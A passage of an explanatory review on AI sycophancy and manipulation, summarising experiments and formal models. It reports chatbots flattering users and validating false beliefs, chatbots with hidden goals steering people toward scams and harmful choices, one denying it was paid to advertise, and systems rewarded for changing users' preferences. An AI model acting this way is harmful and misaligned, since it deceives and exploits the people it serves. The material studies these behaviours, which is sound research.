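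The researchers then asked 200 people to discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and asked 198 others to get feedback from one on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. They may have disliked being challenged more than they enjoyed extra flattery.

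Naveed and Fain found no clear differences between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails. With only about 50 people using each version in each study, they could have missed small effects. The policy discussions also had no correct answers, so people had little chance to benefit from the objective version's greater accuracy.

People may not notice sycophancy while concentrating on a task. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solving technical problems gave similarly high ratings to a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Some attributed the differences they noticed to their own questions. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed with a mistaken theory the participant still believed.

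People easily recognise sycophancy when researchers ask them about it directly. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' sycophancy ratings for the more and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large gap. But a thumbs-up button records only whether the user liked the answer.

### Evidence that people dislike or resist flattery

Some users notice sycophancy without being asked. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online posts about ChatGPT and found users who were annoyed by its constant agreement and no longer trusted its judgment. Some lost motivation when they realised their confidence had rested on flattery. Others valued the validation, and some used the chatbot for emotional support. For them, a thumbs-up for reassurance may reflect a preference they would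 endorse.

The best evidence that sycophantic advice can still be useful comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. People first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chatbot.

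The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to the chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Talking to the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a correct answer.

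The more sycophantic version, with a slant of 59 percentage points, brought people's views together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not drive them apart. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the facts and counterarguments even in slanted advice, and that those who were used to flattery discounted it. The chatbot had less of a moderating effect on people who seldom used AI, which supports this explanation.

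These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbot advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval. People may also be more open to counterarguments about an investment than about a quarrel in which they feel wronged.

The effect may also depend on how the task uses feedback. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a rule with a chatbot's help. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI may strengthen confirmation bias.

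### How users rate harmful conversations

Experiments can't show how people rate such advice in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead someone to believe something false, make moral judgments that don't reflect their values, or act against those values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest for severity.

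Severe cases were rare. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, such as replying "CONFIRMED" to someone who thought they were under surveillance. Users usually asked for such judgments and seldom objected to them.

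Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, whether the potential disempowerment involved beliefs, values or actions.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the potential harm had occurred. Some users, for example, sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then told Claude that it didn't sound like them. Ratings were below average when users' actions or value judgments had been distorted, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify such cases. But when users had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average.

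This creates a problem for OpenAI's plan, announced after the GPT-4o episode, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone who regrets sending a message could report that in a later rating, but someone who was misled by a chatbot and still believes what it said is less likely to report a problem.

The ratings do not prove that users liked the harmful parts of these conversations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and users did not see an alternative reply. Someone might have given a thumbs-up because Claude was patient or wrote well. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and the researchers usually measured the potential for harm instead of harm itself.

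Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would amplify the problem. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 prompts and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to elicit disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of these 32 times, and the researchers used the reward model to select the best answers. On these prompts, selecting answers this way neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much.

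### How current models compare

Anthropic says in its summary of the study that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next but has not disappeared. But the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't tell whether the rise was due to the models, the people giving ratings or the subjects they discussed.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and newer models were not more sycophantic than older ones. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Naveed and Fain found that the more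 recent GPT-5.4-mini still agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a test about language technology research.

Researchers cannot reliably rank companies from such results, because the tests measure different things. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures agreement with factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures behaviour such as validating users and accepting their account of a situation. Most tests also access the models through a programming interface, where the models may behave differently than they do in the apps people normally use.

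Cheng and colleagues think companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it. Conlon and Schwardmann see no commercial pressure to increase it, because people in their experiment liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot less. Both could be right if current models already flatter about as much as users like. A more candid chatbot might then get lower ratings, as Naveed and Fain's objective version did, even if its answers were more accurate.

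## Does knowing hidden preferences make an AI more able to influence people?

A chatbot that has learned which users reward flattery has learned where those users' judgement fails, which is different from learning what they value. A host who knows that a guest loves salad can please them by serving it. If the host also knows that the guest can't stop eating chips, the host can get them to eat more, whether or not they are glad afterwards.

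Either kind of knowledge helps a system predict what people will do, so it might also help the system influence them. A simulation shows how the effects of the two kinds could differ, and experiments on real people test how much either one adds to a system's influence.

### A simulated video recommender

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five numbers describe features of a video that people may value, such as its genre and storyline. Another five describe tricks that hold attention, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching numbers for their preferences and five for their weaknesses. The chance that the user watches the whole video is:

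P(watch) = exp(−ΔR² − Δp²)

Here ΔR is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δp is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The smaller either distance is, the more likely the user is to watch, but only the distance from their preferences affects what watching is worth to them:

value of watching = 10 − 100ΔR²

Whatever the user would otherwise be doing has a value of 0, so watching makes them worse off if ΔR² is above 0.1.

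Suppose one video has a ΔR² of 0.05 and a Δp² of 0.8. The user has a 43% chance of watching it to the end, and gains 5 if they do. A second video suits the user less (ΔR² of 0.15) but exploits their weaknesses better (Δp² of 0.1). The user has a 78% chance of watching that one to the end, and loses 5 if they do. A recommender that maximizes completed views will pick the second video.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew users' preferences and weaknesses, and aimed for completed views, got 77% of its videos watched and left users worse off, with an average value of about −2.4. One that always picked the video closest to the user's preferences got only 46% watched but left users better off, at about +3. Both systems knew the user's preferences, so the difference comes from their goals, not from that knowledge.

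Gorman and Armstrong also compared three recommenders that all aimed for completed views but started with different information. One was given only the user's preferences, one only the user's weaknesses, and one neither. Each then learned more from what the user watched. All three left users worse off, but the one given only preferences did the least harm. It began with videos that suited the user, then did more harm as it learned their weaknesses. The one given only weaknesses started out more harmful and became less so as it learned the user's preferences. Over time, all three moved towards the −2.4 of the fully informed system.

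Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI that knows people's weaknesses is more dangerous than one that knows their preferences. In their simulation, however, this difference shrinks as the systems learn. With enough data, a recommender with the wrong goal produces much the same results whichever kind of knowledge it starts with.

Several of the results follow directly from the formulas. Preferences and weaknesses have equal weight in the chance of watching, so the systems that knew only one of them got equally many views. Serving preferences had to be better for users, because nothing else counted towards their welfare. The researchers also chose the 10 in the second formula. If they had chosen 15, every completed video would have been worth 5 more, and the fully informed system would have left users about 1.5 better off (−2.4 + 0.77 × 5). Serving preferences would still have been better,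 at about 5.3, but aiming for views would no longer have harmed users on average.

The simulation also starts with each feature labelled as a preference or a weakness, and those labels can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The simulation can show how a recommender might exploit people, but not how easily real people give in.

### Steering people towards worse choices

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 people. About half considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest considered emotional problems, such as criticism at work. Everyone worked through three imaginary situations, each with one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a likely scam, a product over budget and one with a costly subscription. For emotional problems, they were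 withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to help the user, and another had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options. A third had the same hidden goal and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. The table shows the share of decisions in which the person's favourite option changed for the worse or for the better.

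| Decision and change | Neutral chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases.) The hidden goal had a large effect, and adding the list of tactics barely changed it. Between 76% and 87% of the people who used a manipulative chatbot described it as helpful. The researchers didn't ask directly about ulterior motives, but some people mentioned signs of one. For purchases, 13% of people mentioned such signs when the chatbot had only the hidden goal, and 29% did when it also had the tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%.

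The experiment can't show whether knowing about the user helped the chatbots influence people, because all three, including the neutral one, received the participant's answers to a short personality questionnaire. The manipulative versions were also instructed to consider the weaknesses that go with each trait. None of the five traits reliably predicted whose choices got worse. Sabour and colleagues report that people with lower self-esteem were easier to manipulate on purchases, but they tested 27 characteristics and circumstances for each of two types of decision. Two of those 54 tests reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about three.

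The choices were also hypothetical. Participants played an invented user and picked between unbranded products with no money at stake, so they had less reason to resist bad advice than someone spending their own savings. A change "for the worse" could also mean swapping one harmful option for another. These problems probably don't explain all of the effect, which was large, but the problems make it hard to say how often such a chatbot would succeed outside the experiment.

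### Hidden advertising in chatbot answers

A more ordinary reason for companies to give a chatbot a hidden goal is to sell things. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers. A language model assigned each new subject a user raised to one of 576 interest categories and inferred the user's age, interests and personality from their messages. The software then randomly picked one of about ten products for that category, and the chatbot mentioned the product wherever it seemed relevant.

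The researchers randomly assigned 179 people to a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or ads labelled "Sponsored". Each type had two versions, one using GPT-4o and one using the older GPT-3.5. Participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They spent about half an hour on tasks such as writing a story or planning meals.

Between 67% and 88% of the people who received ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Of the 119 people in these groups, 27 asked the chatbot about a product it had advertised. Some people mistook the links for references. This may be why participants rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than without ads. But when GPT-4o rated a smaller model's answers to a standard set of questions, it gave lower scores to those with ads.

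The labels did little to inform people. About half of the people shown them didn't notice them, and only a handful clicked to find out more. More people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. When one participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no. Once people knew about the ads, many called them manipulative or intrusive.

Tang and colleagues measured users' opinions of the chatbot, not their purchases, and only about 30 people used each version. Every version with ads also profiled its users, so the study can't show whether the profiles made the ads more effective. It shows that a chatbot can build a profile quickly. One participant told the chatbot it was "psychic" after it inferred that they had a postgraduate degree. Another thought their profile was creepy, though not completely accurate.

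In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants believed they would receive the book they chose. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

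When a search page listed sponsored books first, people chose one 22.4% of the time. When a chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally, the figure was 26.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books, the figure was 61.2%. The experiment used five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with no reliable differences between them. With a warning and labels on the sponsored books, the figure was 55.5%, a drop that could also be due to chance.

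The sponsored books were selected at random, so the chatbots achieved this without matching products to hidden preferences. They did know what people had said they wanted to read, and they often presented a sponsored book as a good fit for that person. These personalised pitches were associated with more sponsored choices, but casting doubt on the other books and describing them perfunctorily were each more strongly associated with them. The researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbots used, so they can't be sure which ones caused people to choose sponsored books.

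The researchers also offered participants a dollar in place of the book. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else, which the researchers take as a sign that the chatbots had produced real conviction. However, more than 60% of every group took the dollar, even though the books cost $7.40 on average. Most participants apparently didn't care much which book they got, and people who care less may be easier to influence.

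### Studies in which tailoring helped

Many fears about hidden preferences go back to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that claimed to have swayed voters in 2016 by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) describes the method as inferring traits such as personality from people's online behaviour, then writing messages to suit each person. The company's claims are poor evidence that this works, but researchers have tested similar methods.

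In an early field experiment involving more than 3.5 million people, Sandra Matz and colleagues predicted the personalities of social media users and showed them Facebook ads to match. The matched ads affected what people bought. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* points out that Matz's team studied only two traits, extraversion and openness to experience, and did not claim that every individual could be targeted successfully.

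Language models make such messages much cheaper to write. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write iPhone ads for different personalities. After seeing the ad written for extraverts, people were willing to pay about $33 more for each standard deviation they scored higher in extraversion. The equivalent figure for openness was $19, but that result was less certain. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), political ads that matched people's openness kept their persuasive advantage even when people knew about the targeting.

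Tailoring may also make an AI more persuasive in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people briefly debate subjects such as school uniforms with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including their age, education and political affiliation. People who debated an informed GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated an uninformed human. The odds were 22% higher for GPT-4 without the facts, a difference that could be due to chance.

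By these figures, the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about half (1.81 / 1.22 = 1.48). The direct difference between the two versions was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04), with 150 debates for each. The informed version was also instructed to use the facts to be more persuasive, which may have changed how it argued in general. Human debaters who received the same facts were no more persuasive than those who didn't.

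### Large experiments in which tailoring added little

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored messages with the best general argument GPT-4 could write. Participants provided up to nine facts about themselves and then read a short message on one of four political issues. Tailored messages raised support for a position by an average of 4.83 percentage points, and general ones by 6.20. The difference could be due to chance, but the results show no benefit from tailoring. Messages tailored using nine facts were no more persuasive than those using one.

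The researchers also gave some people messages tailored to the wrong facts, which raised support by only 3.12 points. On NATO, wrongly tailored messages had an effect of 0.96 points, correctly tailored ones 5.62 and general ones 8.37. Comparing only the two kinds of tailored message would have made tailoring look effective, although the general messages had a larger effect than either.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People talked with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data, including training a model to pick the reply most likely to persuade a particular person. The data included people's starting opinions and the reasons they gave for them, and in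 some versions nine facts such as age and political party.

Overall, personal data made the models 0.43 percentage points more persuasive (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point. By comparison, a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were about 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

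Other studies have had similar results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment on environmental behaviour. Tests with simulated users suggested that a personalised chatbot would work much better than the ordinary version, but it did no better with real people.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Studies of personality-matched ads mostly tested whether an ad works better on people it suits than on people it doesn't. That can be true even if a good general ad would work at least as well on everyone, as the NATO results show. A company or campaign deciding whether to collect personal data needs to know how tailored messages compare with its best general one.

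The results also depend on what a study measures. Several of the positive findings come from asking people how persuasive an ad was or how much they would pay, while both of Hackenburg's experiments measured changes in opinion. People may find a message appealing without changing their minds. Tailoring might also work better for products than for politics, because an ad can change which feature of a phone people think about, while a political argument has to overcome a view they already hold. But this can't fully explain the difference, since the study of debates with GPT-4 also measured agreement on political and social questions.

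Tailoring may have had more effect in those debates because GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't supply the long series of facts that worked so well for Hackenburg and colleagues. The debate study may also have overestimated the effect, as small studies often do when their results only just reach significance. The estimate of 0.43 points, based on far more people, is a better guide to what a few personal facts add to a political conversation.

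The quality of the profile is another possible explanation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, notes that studies using psychological data have tended to find larger effects than those using demographic data, but cautions that the studies also differ in many other ways. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may lack information about a given group's views, or may reduce its members to a stereotype. Their participants hardly noticed the tailoring, as those who read a correctly tailored message were only about four percentage points more likely than the others to think it would appeal to people somewhat like themselves.

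However, richer data didn't solve the problem in the larger experiment. The models had people's own explanations of their views, which should be more useful than their ages, but these explanations added less than a point.

Personalisation can backfire when the profile is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised donation appeals raised more money than general ones in one of two studies. Appeals personalised for the wrong person did worse than general ones in both. The researchers think this is because a message that seems meant for someone else feels less relevant than a general one.

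Length of contact may matter most for AI assistants, but these experiments typically used a single message or one conversation of around ten minutes. An assistant that talks to someone every day could try different approaches and keep the ones that work on that person, as the simulated recommender did with its videos. Chatbots trained on feedback from simulated users have learned to single out the users who reward harmful advice, but real people may be less predictable or may become suspicious over time.

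### Inferred preferences

Most of the experiments on tailoring used facts that people had disclosed in a questionnaire. A system that infers preferences can get them wrong, and a wrong guess may reduce persuasion more than a correct one increases it. Suppose a correct profile adds 0.43 points of persuasion, as in the larger political experiment, and a wrong one subtracts 3.08, the gap between general and wrongly tailored messages in the earlier experiment. The system would then have to be right about 88% of the time to do better than a general message. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from different kinds of study and a real profile is usually partly right. But it suggests that a doubtful guess about someone's hidden motives could make a persuader less effective.

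Matz's Facebook experiment used inferred personalities. Its results suggest that even imperfect inferences can affect sales across a large population, but they don't show that a chatbot can find and exploit one person's hidden preference.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. In the study, 24 people each held four conversations through a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In every conversation, GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion the person held. In two of them, it also received the measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

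Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the measurements. Opinions moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

These are large effects for such a small study, but the chatbot always received the measurements and the instructions together. The instructions alone might have made it more persuasive, perhaps by changing its style. Its replies contained a question 68% of the time with the measurements and instructions, compared with 92% without either. In an earlier test, judges detected emotional adaptation in nearly all replies written with both, but in only 15% of those written with the instructions alone, so the measurements did affect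 what the chatbot wrote. It may still have misread people, and random numbers might have had the same effect. Wei and colleagues measured momentary bodily reactions rather than stable preferences.

The results so far show that a chatbot with a hidden goal can change many people's choices, and that disclosed personal facts add little to a good political argument. They don't show how much an inferred preference adds. To measure that, researchers could keep the chatbot, its goal and its instructions the same, and vary only whether its profile of the user contains preferences inferred from the user's own chats, from a stranger's chats, or none. If users' own profiles changed their choices no more than a stranger's did, the chatbot's influence would not depend on knowing their hidden preferences.

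## When does acting on an inferred preference become manipulation?

A chatbot can influence people without manipulating them. Doctors, teachers and friends change what people do, often by noticing something the person hasn't mentioned. Suppose a user has just moved to a new city and now chats late every night, and the chatbot infers that they are lonely. It might suggest joining a local choir, ask another friendly question whenever the user is about to log off, or offer a paid "companion" subscription at one in the morning, just after the user has described an upsetting phone call.

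The inference is the same in all three cases and may be correct in each, so its accuracy can't distinguish help from manipulation. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed tests based on how the system uses the inference, but these tests sometimes conflict.

### Hidden influence

In the most influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe manipulation as hidden influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) quotes their definition, which involves "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting their "decision-making vulnerabilities". On this view, manipulation undermines people's autonomy because they can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it.

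Prolonging the chat fits the definition well, since the user probably takes each question for friendly interest. The choir suggestion doesn't fit if the chatbot gives its reason, for example that the user mentioned not knowing anyone in the city. Even without an explanation, the suggestion doesn't exploit a weakness in how the user makes decisions.

The subscription is harder to classify. The user can see that the chatbot is selling something, but not that software chose when to make the offer. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and that it's unclear which of these should count as covertness. Few people know how any recommender system works, so under a strict test nearly all of them would be covert.

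The company could also label the offer "We show this to people who seem lonely". The influence would no longer be hidden, but it might still work. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Neither description fits a lonely user who reads the label, wishes they could resist, and pays anyway. The user wasn't convinced by an argument. They also could have closed the app, whereas coercion, in a definition the paper cites, leaves someone only one acceptable choice.

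Other accounts handle this case better. The philosopher Robert Noggle's review includes theories of manipulation as trickery, as bypassing reason and as pressure. A chatbot that begs the user not to leave applies pressure without hiding anything. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covertness generally means more manipulation, but warns that relying on covertness can backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user can't see.

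Covertness is also hard to measure. Researchers can ask users whether they noticed a system trying to change their behaviour, but users may misunderstand how the system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include: covertness, incentive, intent and harm. They do not settle on a single definition.

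A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for long conversations, and lonely people chat for longer. The path then runs through the user's loneliness, so the chatbot has an incentive to keep the user lonely. If it recommended joining a choir and the user became less lonely, it would earn less reward.

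A system may never act on an incentive, perhaps because it was trained too little to discover the opportunity. The concept of intent is meant to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. If friendly questions stopped keeping users online and the chatbot switched to unfinished stories, it would seem to be pursuing longer chats. This sense of intent implies nothing about the system's moral status, and its designers remain responsible for what it does.

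One way to judge harm is to compare how the person fares with how they would have fared without the system's action. But it is hard to know what would have happened, because without the extra questions the user might have gone to sleep, phoned a friend or watched videos until three in the morning. Comparing the user with their earlier self doesn't solve the problem, because people change anyway, often for the better.

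Each feature also causes problems as part of a definition. Requiring an incentive would exclude cases where a system could manipulate someone by accident. Leaving out intent would count such accidents as manipulation, but there is no agreed way to measure intent. Requiring harm would exclude influence that seems both manipulative and beneficial. For example, changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations because people tend to keep the preselected option.

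A chatbot can also manipulate someone by telling the truth. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who keeps someone off a plane by talking about real crashes. Similarly, the chatbot could accurately tell the lonely user that many people find evenings alone the hardest, just before offering the subscription.

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition would include a maths tutor's choice of exercises to improve a student's understanding, even if the student asked for the help.

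### Choosing badly by one's own standards

In an appendix to their paper on inferring preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann propose a test that doesn't depend on secrecy. A system overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their usual behavior leads to high regret, meaning a result far worse by their own standards than the best one the system could have produced.

Suppose a chatbot offers a user a month's subscription that costs 20 but is worth 8 by the user's own standards. The user would decline it in the afternoon but accepts it at one in the morning and loses 12. If the chatbot's best alternative was to say nothing, the offer has a regret of 12, whether or not the user knew why the chatbot made it at that hour.

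Now suppose the chatbot could have suggested the choir, which would have been worth 30 to the user. The regret from selling the subscription rises to 42, and the regret from saying nothing becomes 30. A chatbot that merely fails to help could therefore count as overriding the user's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition has no natural zero point.

They also admit that the test doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. If a lie would get the user to a choir they end up loving, the test gives no reason to object to the lie. In the appendix, they warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. The test also requires the system to know what the user really wants, which behaviour alone can't show.

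The accounts give different verdicts on some uses of the same inference:

| What the chatbot does | Hidden influence | The four features | High regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a choir and explains why | No | Neither covert nor harmful | No |
| Lies to get the user to a choir they enjoy | Yes | Covert, but perhaps not harmful | No |
| Prolongs the chat without the user noticing | Yes | Incentive and covertness; harm depends on the comparison | Only if the user would rather have stopped |
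| Openly sells a subscription at a weak moment | No | Incentive and probably harm, but little covertness | Yes |

The lie takes away the user's chance to decide, while the open sale exploits a moment when they decide badly. Both seem wrong, which suggests that testing for secrecy or regret alone is not enough. A cautious designer could reject anything that fails either test, though the regret test would first need a fairer baseline than the best possible outcome.

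### Changing a preference and then satisfying it

So far, the user's preferences have stayed the same. But suppose the user talks to the chatbot every night for a year and gradually comes to prefer it to people. The user is now satisfied and says so, but might have been horrified by this prospect a year earlier.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models such cases mathematically. A person in the model can be in different "cognitive states", which include their beliefs, emotions and preferences, and each state has its own reward function. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

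In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, then showing him one a day for n days gives:

total score = −100 + 100(n − 1)

The total is 0 after two days, 100 after three and 2,800 after thirty. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, and plans at least three days ahead, will therefore convert him. The original Bob wants never to see such content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob always wants to see it, so no course of action is best for both.

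Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states and cannot return to the first after entering the second. If the system can get a higher average score in the second state than it ever could in the first, and it plans far enough ahead, its best strategy is to move the person into the second state.

The numbers give no reason to favour the original Bob, though most readers will side with him. The same numbers would fit someone who dreads joining a choir, goes because a friend insists, and comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues also point out that retelling the story can make the influence look desirable without changing the mathematics. Deciding which version of the person's preferences should count requires a normative assumption.

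They compare eight possible assumptions, all of which have problems.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning them into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores the objections of their earlier selves |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better preferences than that |
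| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often leaves the system unable to do anything useful |
| The person now, with no planning ahead | Can still reward clickbait |
| One version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version they could become | Often allows only doing nothing |

A recommender system trained on clicks over time resembles the first row. A chatbot trained on people's ratings resembles the second, because people rate an answer after reading it. The chatbot can then get a high rating by changing the reader's mind, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy can be understood this way.

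Sticking to someone's original preferences can also go wrong, even though it seems safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that followed that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him writing it after he had come to hate it. Similarly, if the lonely user said on the first night that they wanted no company but the chatbot's, the system would hold them to it.

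Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing how far ahead a system plans can't reliably remove every bad incentive. Planning only one reply ahead would stop a chatbot from learning a year-long strategy for changing someone, but the chatbot could still learn to use clickbait, which needs only one step. It would have to plan further ahead to account for clickbait reducing users' trust.

The last row is their own proposal, ParetoUD. It requires every version of the person to judge the system's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. Among the options that pass, the system must pick one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. This would allow the choir suggestion if both the lonely user and the sociable person they might become approved of it. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that passes.

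It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for an assistant that someone already relies on. The model assumes that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change. A real system would have to infer both, which makes the practical problem harder.

### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, because people form them partly through interaction, so designers should set limits on the influence instead. They describe preferences as having four layers, which are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system should try to improve the person's well-being within five constraints, which in the case of the lonely user would mean roughly the following:

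- It shouldn't set the layers against each other, for example by feeding a nightly urge to chat at the expense of a commitment to make friends.
- When the user looks back at the end, they should endorse what happened.
- It shouldn't move the user's preferences too far or too fast.
- It shouldn't worsen factual errors that shape what the user wants, such as a false belief that old friends don't want to hear from them.
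- The less certain it is about what the user wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The third constraint compares the person's expected preferences with what they would be under some baseline, such as having no chatbot. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the system has to satisfy:

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

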